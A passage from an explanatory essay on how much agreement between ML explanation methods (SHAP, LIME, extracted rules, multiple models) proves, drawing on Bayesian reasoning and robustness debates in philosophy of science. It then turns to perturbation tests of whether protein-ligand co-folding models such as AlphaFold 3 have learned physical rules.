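Random variation within each method also limits how closely two methods can agree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation by rerunning KernelSHAP and LIME on unchanged cases, then tests whether replacing exact numbers with ranges changes the scores more than rerunning does. For age, it did in all six conditions with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME. If two methods differ no more than two runs of the same method do, random variation alone could explain the difference.

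### A combined score for rules and SHAP

*CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) measures agreement between SHAP and extracted rules. The system helps analysts investigate suspicious traffic on the networks that control solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. A classifier predicts the type of attack, and the system explains each prediction with SHAP and with rules extracted from a surrogate model.

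If the rules use the set of features *F*, the system compares them with the top *k* SHAP features, where *k* = max(1, |*F*|). The consistency score is

*S* = 0.45 × *O* + 0.10 × *D* + 0.45 × *C*.

Here *O* is the overlap between the two sets, *D* is agreement on direction, and *C* is the share of the rules' features that are among the top SHAP features. *D* gets little weight because a SHAP value and a branch of the surrogate can disagree on direction even when both identify a relevant feature.

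Overlap and coverage measure almost the same thing here, because the two sets have the same size. If the rules use five features and three of them are in SHAP's top five, coverage is 3/5. Overlap is also 3/5, or 3/7 if the denominator is the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The number of shared features determines both values, so 90% of the weight depends on a single count. The formula doesn't subtract the overlap expected by chance.

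The system then uses the score to adjust the classifier's confidence:

verified confidence = confidence × (0.5 + 0.5*V*), where *V* = max(*S*, 0.5*Q*).

*Q* is a quality score for the rules, with a weight of 0.65 on the surrogate's fidelity and 0.35 on the number of rules relative to *k*. Full agreement leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged, and the lowest possible scores halve it.

Agreement between SHAP and the rules is evidence about how the classifier reached its answer, but this adjustment applies it to the classifier's confidence about which attack is taking place. A classifier can mistake one attack for another and still have perfectly consistent explanations.

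Popoola and colleagues had a language model use the evidence to rank possible attacks. Given the initial alert and the classifier's output, it ranked the correct label first for four of six attack types. With the rules and SHAP values added, it did so for two, and it ranked "cold restart" first for five of the six. Six attack types are too few to show that the explanations did harm, and the results show no benefit.

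### What two favourable results are worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much agreement should change someone's mind. Take the hypothesis that a model has learned a particular rule, and call a result favourable if it is what one would hope to see in that case, such as a high rank for the rule's features. Then

odds after the results = odds before × P(results if learned) / P(results if not learned).

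Suppose, purely for illustration, that each method gives a favourable result with probability 0.9 when the model has learned the rule and 0.4 when it hasn't. One favourable result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The effect of a second one depends on how the two methods' errors are related:

| Relation between the methods | Both favourable if learned | Both favourable if not learned | Factor | Probability, starting from 50% |
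| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.16 | 5.06 | 84% |
| Second copies the first half the time, otherwise independent | 0.855 | 0.28 | 3.05 | 75% |
| Second always copies the first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Same false alarms, independent misses | 0.81 | 0.4 | 2.03 | 67% |

In the second row, the probability that both are favourable is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) if the model has learned the rule and 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) if it hasn't.

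The last row shows that shared false alarms are what weaken the evidence from agreement. If the second method always repeats the first one's false alarms, its favourable result can't rule out any of them, and the two results together are slightly weaker evidence than one method's result alone.

Adding more methods doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that in 20% of the cases where a model hasn't learned the rule, correlated features make every method give a favourable result. The probability of unanimous agreement is then at least 0.2 if the model hasn't learned the rule and at most 1 if it has, so agreement can multiply the odds that the model has learned the rule by at most five, however many methods are used.

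Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if each method alone provides weak evidence. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with tagged dog photographs, four attribution methods highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the model relied on it. Each result therefore multiplies the odds that the model relies on the tag by a factor close to 1. If the methods err independently, their combined factor is the product of the four, which is also close to 1.

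### Robustness and the variety of evidence

Philosophers of science have long debated how much weight to give agreement between different lines of evidence. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring it agree. For example, people trust that a table is real because they see and feel its edges in the same place.

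Wimsatt supports this with a calculation from reliability theory. If an argument is a chain of *m* steps, each with an independent probability *p* of being wrong, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With ten steps and *p* = 0.1, that is 35%. If *m* separate arguments support the same conclusion, each with the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, they all fail with probability *p*ᵐ. With three arguments and *p* = 0.1, that is 0.1%.

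The calculation assumes independence, and Wimsatt warns that robustness can be illusory when people wrongly take independence for granted. He cites work by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske on personality tests, where two traits can appear related only because researchers measured both with the same method.

Wimsatt took the term from the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 applied it to theoretical models. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

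Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected this reasoning. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they considered it a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Deriving the same result from another model adds no observation of the world. Anything that follows from all the models must be true if at least one of them is true, but Levins described all of his models as false.

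Weisberg answered with a new account of the practice, and other defenders argued that the models' simplifications can be independent in a probabilistic sense. Margherita Harris replied in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that this kind of independence isn't feasible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes that the proposed condition fails and that agreement between models doesn't establish that their shared result is true, but defends the value of showing that a result is robust.

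A related debate concerns measurements, which do add observations. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, showed that it can fail. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability *r* and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. The two instruments provide more confirmation only if

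2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1.

If *r* and *a* are both 0.2, the left side is 1.28, so one instrument used twice is better. A randomiser with *a* = 0.2 would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random. If an unreliable source is instead systematically biased, it gives the same answer every time and repetition reveals nothing. With *r* and *a* still at 0.2, and the hypothesis being exactly what the instruments measure, two positive reports multiply the odds as follows:

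| Source of the two reports | Unreliable instruments are random | Unreliable instruments are biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same instrument | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| Two independent instruments | 5.06 | 5.06 |

Claveau's change restores the thesis for comparisons between full independence and full dependence, but partial independence complicates the result. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* later found that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that both earlier models assume an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information, and develops a model without that assumption.

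Explanation methods have both random error and bias. Rerunning SHAP with a new sample of background cases tests for random error, and stable scores suggest there is little of it. But if SHAP credits the wrong feature because two features are correlated, it will probably do so again on the next run, so only a method without that bias could expose the mistake.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower confidence in a hypothesis when one instrument tests two of its consequences. Suppose that each consequence has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, and that *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9. One positive report multiplies the odds by 1.2, but two together multiply them by only 1.1, because the second makes it more likely that the instrument gives positive reports regardless of the truth. An explanation method that gives a favourable result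 for every rule anyone asks about is suspect for the same reason. Testing it on a rule that the model certainly doesn't follow would help to show whether it gives favourable results regardless of what the model has learned.

### Why explanation methods are rarely independent

Methods that explain the same model often share sources of error. If they use the same file of cases, they lack the same cases, such as the 70-year-olds without a library card. If they use the same background sample, an unrepresentative sample distorts both explanations. LIME and the usual form of SHAP also create unrealistic cases when features are correlated, and the model's behaviour on those cases can make both explanations misleading in the same way.

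Some methods agree because they compute nearly the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values are the same quantity, and that a version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between inputs become small. Agreement within such a pair tests whether the software is correct more than whether the explanation is correct.

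The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this pattern. On COMPAS, simple gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But the methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other.

The choice of features also affects how much methods agree. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when both scored the same large patches of the image. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

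Researchers can also train a model so that explanations of it agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, describe a training method that lets developers control how much explainers disagree. This may be convenient for users who would otherwise get conflicting explanations. But when training has rewarded agreement between two explainers, that reward could account for their agreement whether or not the explanations are faithful.

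### Rules built from a feature ranking

Other researchers build the agreement into the explanation. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, wanted surrogates that use the same features as the model they imitate, as well as giving the same outputs. Their algorithm takes a ranking of the model's features and builds one rule for each case:

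1. It starts with an empty rule and considers only conditions on the top-ranked feature.
2. It adds the next feature in the ranking to the set it may use, and looks for a condition that makes the rule more precise.
3. It continues down the ranking, then removes conditions that the rule doesn't need.

The ranking can come from permutation importance, which gives one order for the whole model, or from SHAP, which gives a different order for each case.

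Kozielski and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 datasets with three kinds of model. They compared the features in each rule with the same number of the model's top-ranked features. Inclusion is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, and tau measures how closely the two sets agree on feature order. The table gives means for rules built with and without the permutation-importance ranking.

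| Model | Inclusion without ranking | Inclusion with ranking | Tau without ranking | Tau with ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't confirm the ranking, because the algorithm used the ranking to build the rules. Given a random ranking, it would still try the top features first, and its rules would probably match that ranking much better than rules built without it. We should therefore expect high consistency whether the ranking is right or wrong, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. The same applies to any agreement between SHAP and the rules from RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to find them.

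The rules' fidelity is a better test, since following the ranking doesn't guarantee it. If the ranking identified the features the model uses, following it might help the rules reproduce the model's outputs. Kozielski and colleagues found that fidelity could instead fall, slightly with the SHAP rankings and clearly with the permutation-importance ranking. This doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong, because a single ranking for the whole model may suit some cases badly. But it gives no evidence that greater consistency made the rules a better description of the model.

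The low figures for rules built without a ranking are more informative, because nothing forced those rules to match the ranking. For random forests, at least half of the rules had no feature in common with the top of the ranking. Anchors, which also builds rules without a ranking, scored higher on the 21 datasets where it was fast enough to test, with a mean inclusion between 0.34 and 0.52 and a mean tau between 0.19 and 0.40.

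### Agreement between explainers, models and experts

So far, "agreement" has mostly meant that several explainers give similar results for one model. People also look for agreement between several equally accurate models, or between an explanation and experts. Each of these bears on a different hypothesis:

| What agrees | Hypothesis it supports | What may still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several explainers of one model | The explanation matches the model | The model may rely on an artifact |
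| Explanations of several accurate models | The pattern comes from the data, not from one training run | All the models may have learned the same artifact |
| An explanation and experts | The explanation names features that matter in the domain | The explanation may not match the model |

The library-card model illustrates all three. Two faithful explainers will agree, correctly, that it relies on the card. Other models trained on the same file may also use the card, since the card predicts every label. An explainer that wrongly attributes the model's predictions to age will satisfy any expert who knows the regulations.

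*XALIGN* (2026), which compares LIME with two versions of SHAP, similarly says that agreement makes it less likely that an explanation is a product of one technique, but doesn't prove that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) is more cautious and warns that agreement between two methods can't by itself establish that either is faithful. Both are compatible with the calculation above, in which agreement raises the odds by an amount that depends on the methods' errors.

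Different models can fit the same data equally well (model multiplicity), so their explanations may disagree. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models that gave the same predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In one example, two models both rated a defendant as high-risk, but SHAP gave the most weight to prior convictions in one and to age in the other.

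Models of the same type, such as two sets of decision trees, usually agreed with each other much more than a tree-based model agreed with a linear one. In a linear model with weights *w*, the SHAP value of feature *j* is *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − mean of *x*ⱼ), so it can't depend on any other feature. A tree-based model can learn, for instance, that experience matters more for people with more education, and its SHAP values for experience will then depend on education.

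SHAP may be right about both models despite such disagreement, but the disagreement affects how strong the evidence from agreement is. When Thackshanaramana trained tree-based models on the same data, the correlation was 1.000, as one would expect of near-copies. Agreement between a tree-based model and a linear one is less predictable, so it is better evidence that the pattern comes from the data. Neither kind of agreement can show whether the pattern is a rule or an artifact.

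Agreement with experts can also be less independent than it looks. An analyst who tries several methods and settings and stops when the ranking looks sensible has selected for agreement with existing beliefs. If one of the methods was likely to produce a sensible ranking anyway, the result would look much the same even if the model had learned something else.

### Testing agreement against a null distribution

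In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreement on real signs of disease from agreement on background noise. They studied networks that detect sick chickens from sound recordings. Fans and machinery make constant noise in barns, and networks can use it as a shortcut if it differs between recordings of healthy and sick birds. Several networks may then agree on the noise, and masking it will lower their confidence, so neither agreement nor faithfulness reveals the shortcut.

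Their method works on a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each frequency is at each moment:

1. Four networks with different designs classify the recording, and Integrated Gradients scores every cell of the grid for each network.
2. For each network, the method keeps only the highest-scoring cells. This gives a mask with 1 for important cells and 0 for the rest.
3. It calculates the share of the four masks that mark each cell, and counts the cells where this share reaches a level λ of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
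4. It shifts each mask along the time axis by a different random amount, moving whatever passes the end back to the start, and counts again. Many repetitions give the null distribution.
5. It compares the two counts.

The comparison is a false discovery rate, an estimate of how much of the agreement would occur by chance:

FDR(λ) = (*N*₀(λ) + 1) / (*N*(λ) + 1),

where *N*(λ) is the number of cells that reach level λ in the original masks and *N*₀(λ) is the average number after shifting. The reliability score is 1 − FDR, with a minimum of 0. Madabushi and colleagues call a region reliable only if its FDR is low and masking it substantially lowers the networks' confidence.

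If all four networks mark a constant hum throughout the recording, shifting the masks changes nothing. The two counts are equal, the FDR is 1 and the reliability is 0. If they all mark a brief cough, the shifted masks hardly ever line up. Suppose that the cough fills a share ρ of the recording's *T* time steps and covers *F* frequencies. The original masks agree on *F*ρ*T* cells. After shifting, a given cell at one of those frequencies is in all *K* masks with probability ρᴷ, so the expected count is *FT*ρᴷ. Ignoring the added ones, the FDR is therefore

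*FT*ρᴷ / (*F*ρ*T*) = ρᴷ⁻¹.

The formula depends only on how long the sound lasts, so it also predicts what happens to other sounds that all four networks mark perfectly:

| Sound | Share of the recording | FDR | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan that never stops | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Fan that runs half the time | 50% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Cough | 5% | 0.000125 | 0.9999 |
| Click from a faulty sensor | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

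An artifact confined to certain moments would therefore pass the test. If a faulty sensor clicked in every recording of sick birds, all four networks could learn to use the click. Their masks would line up, and masking the click would lower their confidence, so the method would rate the click as reliable, with a slightly higher score than a cough. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that brief artifacts such as clicks can defeat the method. Conversely, a real symptom that lasted throughout the recording, such as continuous wheezing, would get a reliability of 0.

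They tested the method by adding high-frequency noise to every recording of sick birds and none of the healthy ones. An FDR that stayed near 1 at every level of agreement counted as a warning:

| Recordings | Warning | No warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 121 with added noise | 81 | 40 |
| 139 without added noise | 19 | 120 |

The method raised a warning for 67% of the recordings with the artifact and 14% of those without it. If the probability of the artifact is 50% beforehand, a warning raises it to 83% and the absence of a warning lowers it to 28%. The method missed a third of the affected recordings even though it is designed to catch this kind of noise. This may be because the proof requires constant masks, but a network can respond to constant noise more strongly at some moments than at others.

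In the 81 recordings that triggered a warning, masking the regions the four networks agreed on lowered their confidence by averages of 0.45 to 0.85. The networks did depend on those regions, so the explanations would have passed a check of faithfulness alone.

Shifting in time tests whether the networks agree on particular moments, but not whether those moments have anything to do with disease. To test that, someone would have to listen to the recordings, or add a click to a healthy bird's recording and see whether the networks change their answers.

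### When disagreement is informative

If two methods estimate the same quantity with the same settings and disagree by more than their sampling noise, at least one of them is wrong. Methods that estimate different quantities may disagree and both be right. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as what counts as an absent feature or which reference input to use. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct without settling those choices. Shanklin and colleagues reached a related conclusion about conflicting criteria for faithfulness.

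Disagreement between methods can be useful when its cause is known. For the library-card model, marginal and conditional SHAP give age different scores because age and the card are correlated in the data, so the difference is a reason to test which of the two the model uses. *XALIGN* likewise treats regions where methods disagree as places to investigate, because the model may have complicated interactions or little data there.

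The methods may also disagree more often as models become more complex. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for a neural network was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. On a news-classification task, the methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words in most comparisons.

People seldom have a good way to choose between explanation methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same output, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary heuristic, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it.

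Choosing a favourite discards evidence. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, one favourable and one unfavourable result from independent methods multiply the odds by

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375.

The probability that the model has learned the rule falls from 50% to 27%. Someone who reported only the favourable result would raise it from 50% to 69%. The unfavourable result counts for more because, on these numbers, a model that has learned the rule gives an unfavourable result only 10% of the time.

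If SHAP gives distance a high score and LIME doesn't, querying the model with distances on either side of the 50-mile limit often takes less work than computing a third explanation.

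## What happens when the input breaks a known physical rule?

A tester who doesn't know all the rules behind an answer may still know one law that always holds, such as that like charges repel or that two atoms can't occupy the same space. The tester can change an input so that the law requires a different output, then check whether the model's output changes accordingly. This resembles using a dedicated test set, except that the tester only needs to know how the answer should change.

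In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) applied this test to models used in drug research. They made large changes to the inputs, chosen in advance from known chemistry, and looked for outputs that wrongly stayed the same. They distinguish this from adversarial search, in which a program tries many small changes to an input until one causes a large error. Earlier researchers had searched for mutations that should hardly affect a protein but greatly altered the structure AlphaFold 2 predicted for it. Nearly all neural networks without special constraints are too sensitive in this way, so another example is weak evidence about whether a model has learned a law.

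### Proteins, ligands and poses

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, also called residues. Each residue has a side chain, whose size and charge affect what it attracts or repels. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, often a small one that fits into a hollow called the binding site or pocket. Many drugs are ligands, so chemists want to know a ligand's pose, its position and orientation in the pocket.

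Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that researchers have determined by experiment. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √[(1/*n*) Σ *d*ᵢ²],

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i*, and *n* is the number of atoms. A pose usually counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 angstroms (Å). An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the length of a typical chemical bond.

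AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicted about 81% of poses correctly on a standard benchmark, up from 38% for the previous best method. When researchers also specified the binding pocket, it predicted 93% correctly, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a program that scores poses with physics-based formulas.

### Destroying the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their first example was the protein CDK2 with the ligand ATP, whose negatively charged phosphate groups are held in place by positively charged side chains. They replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch the ligand, in three different ways:

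- Glycine has almost no side chain, so it removes the contacts that hold ATP.
- Phenylalanine has a bulky, water-repelling side chain, so it also fills the pocket.
- A chemically dissimilar residue replaces favourable contacts with unfavourable ones.

For the third change, they measured dissimilarity by the Miyata distance,

*d* = √[(Δ*p*/σₚ)² + (Δ*v*/σᵥ)²],

where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume between two residues, and each σ is the standard deviation of those differences. For example, they replaced small, polar aspartate with large tryptophan, at a distance of 4.88.

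All four models placed ATP at or near its true pose, both in the unaltered protein and after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, while the other two moved it only partly out. After the change to dissimilar residues, all four kept ATP in the original site. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

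They then made the same three changes to 285 protein-ligand complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. After each change, the model still predicted the original pose in more than half of the cases it had first got right. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% had the ligand in its original pose, compared with 78% before the changes. The confidence score was therefore a poor warning of these errors. But a model that completely ignored the binding site would have stayed at 78%. If the complexes above the cut-off were similar each time, AlphaFold 3 moved the ligand in a third to nearly half of the cases it had first got right.

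### Changing the ligand

Masters and colleagues also tested changes to the ligand instead of the protein. In one series, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time. This removes hydrogen bonds that hold the sugar in its pocket and makes it bulkier. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually as the number of methyl groups increased, and Boltz-1 kept even the fully methylated sugar close to its original position.

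In another series, they replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. One such group barely changed any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. Chai-1 had been the quickest to respond to methyl groups, so success with one kind of change doesn't guarantee success with another.

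### Was the expected answer right?

These results count against the models only if the altered ligands wouldn't bind. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), Masters and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental data on whether the ligands would bind. They relied on chemical reasoning and, in some cases, simulations that calculate the forces between atoms as the ligand moves in and out of the pocket. The table gives the probability that the ligand is within 2 Å of its original pose.

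| Change | Probability bound in simulation | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 0.61 | All placed ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 0.42 | All kept it there |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two kept it there, two moved it partly |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar residues | 0.00 | All kept it there |
| Glucose, unaltered | 0.91 | All placed it in the pocket |
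| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 | Chai-1 moved it out, the others hardly moved it |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 0.06 | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom had begun to move it |
| ATP with three positive groups | 0.00 | Two moved it partly, two hardly at all |

The phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue results are strong evidence of a fault, because the simulations found no binding. The glycine result is much weaker evidence. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, so the odds of binding fell only from 1.56 to 0.72 and the original pose is still plausible.

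Masters and colleagues write that Chai-1 responded to the first methyl group as expected, but in their simulations glucose with one methyl group still binds 81% of the time, so the three models that left the ligand in place were closer to the simulated result. A model that moved every unfamiliar ligand out of its pocket would pass a test that only used changes that prevent binding, so a test also needs changes that shouldn't affect binding.

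Simulations can also be wrong. In response to a reviewer, Masters and colleagues tried two physics-based methods that need less computation, and neither reliably distinguished altered from unaltered systems. One predicted stronger binding in the phenylalanine pocket than in the original. The researchers concluded that these methods are too inaccurate to settle the question.

The same reviewer pointed out that co-folding models are designed for pairs that do bind. They have to place the ligand somewhere and can't output "doesn't bind", so the best they can do is place it outside the filled pocket or report low confidence. A confident prediction inside the pocket is still misleading, but it may result from the built-in assumption that the pair binds rather than from a failure to learn anything about how molecules fit together.

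### Unfamiliar proteins and unchanged inputs

The altered proteins were also very unlike the training data. AlphaFold 3's training set included the 285 original complexes, but pockets lined with phenylalanine are unlikely to occur in nature. The Protein Data Bank also consists of structures that formed, so training on it does little to teach a model when a ligand won't bind. This may explain the failure, but the failure is still evidence against the claim that the model has learned physics, since like charges repel each other in unfamiliar proteins too.

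Masters and colleagues also tested the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex absent from all four models' training data. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even in the unaltered protein. The other three models predicted it correctly, but kept the same pose after all three changes to the pocket. This failure therefore isn't limited to complexes that a model has memorised exactly.

The input may explain part of the problem. Most co-folding models receive an alignment of related natural sequences as well as the protein's own sequence. The search for relatives may return the same sequences after 11 residues are replaced, which would leave much of the model's input unchanged. Masters and colleagues reply that Chai-1 does not use the information in such alignments and had similar faults.

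In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made disruptive mutations to 200 proteins and compared the predicted structures before and after. They used a similarity score with a maximum of 1, where 0.5 or more means the same overall fold. With 40% of residues mutated, AlphaFold 3's predictions for single-chain proteins still had the same fold on average. The predictions of ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed with far fewer mutations. This is consistent with the alignment keeping AlphaFold 3's predictions stable. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and ESMFold's greater sensitivity doesn't mean that its new structures were right.

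For 15 of the proteins that Feldman and colleagues tested separately, experiments had shown that mutations in particular places make the protein switch to a different fold. When the team mutated those places, AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original fold, with an average similarity of 0.63. The experiments did not necessarily cover every mutant the team generated. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions directly with measured changes in shape and finds that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 have limited accuracy, particularly for single mutations with strong effects.

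### Similarity to the training data

If a model places ligands by recalling similar complexes, it should become less accurate as complexes become less like those in its training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of the four models they compared, which included AlphaFold 3. They defined similarity as

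similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap,

where pocket coverage is the share of the pocket that also occurs in a training complex, and ligand overlap measures how closely the two ligands match in shape, position and chemical features. All four models became much less accurate as similarity fell.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are physically harder to predict by giving a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder. They also copied the pose of the most similar training ligand and adjusted it slightly. For complexes with high similarity, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

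Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1, which made more of the test complexes familiar but didn't noticeably improve accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters notes that accuracy also drops on unfamiliar complexes in the published results of two later models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that models did better on ligands that occur in many different pockets in the training data, so the models may learn something more general when the data are varied enough.

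Other studies disagree about which kind of similarity matters. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, found no clear link between accuracy and similarity in 253 complexes from a large family of drug targets. But when they switched from a version of Boltz-1 to Boltz-2, most of the improvement was in complexes that Boltz-2 had trained on. Some of the team work at Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software for the same task. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that the model Nesso-1 predicted binding strength better for familiar protein families but not for familiar ligands. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 identified binding molecules better when they resembled its training ligands.

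### Hundreds of new Mac1 complexes

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for the models. Mac1 is part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. The team had determined but not published the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, and 489 were clear enough for evaluation. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, Boltz-2 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 40%.

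AlphaFold 3's errors did not correlate meaningfully with how much a ligand resembled the closest one in its training data. It placed some ligands within 1 Å of their true positions even though they had little in common with any training ligand, so it can't have copied those poses from the same molecule in its training data.

This is compatible with the results from Runs N' Poses, because the two studies measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared pockets and poses. A chemically new ligand can bind in a familiar pocket in much the same pose as a known one. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were public before the models' training cutoffs, and most of the new ligands belong to four chemical groups. The Mac1 result therefore shows that the models can generalise to new ligands in a well-studied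 pocket, but not that they can do so in a new pocket.

The models did worse at predicting changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the experimental structures a loop of Mac1 had opened by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted a smaller movement, a twist, in four of the 19 structures that had it and in eight that didn't. Yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that such models learn patterns of contact instead of deeper physics. Some of the shape changes may also depend on neighbouring proteins in the crystal, which aren't part of the models' input.

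The study also tested whether the models could recognise molecules that don't bind. The molecules came from earlier docking searches against three other proteins, and laboratory tests had shown which ones bind. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength | Docking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ₂ receptor | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
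| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was little better than guessing, and slightly worse than guessing for the dopamine receptor. This supports the reviewer's point that the model's predictions presuppose binding, this time with measured answers instead of assumed ones. Boltz-2, which has a separate part trained to predict binding strength, did much better. Kim and colleagues warn that docking had an advantage because it was used to select the molecules.

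### Sampling rare structures from Boltz-2

A single prediction shows only one of the structures a model can produce. Boltz-2 starts from random atomic positions and removes the randomness in steps, so different starting points can lead to different structures. The probability the model assigns to a structure is how often that structure appears across many runs. A structure with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* runs to find, so one with a probability of 0.0009% takes over 100,000 runs.

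Hasyim (2026) developed a faster way to find such structures in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*. His method repeatedly alters the random numbers behind a structure and decides whether to keep the new one. It uses a penalty *V* that grows for kinds of structure it has already found often, and accepts a change from structure *s* to *s*′ with probability

min(1, e^(*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′))).

This favours rare structures, and he then corrects for the penalty to recover the model's own probabilities.

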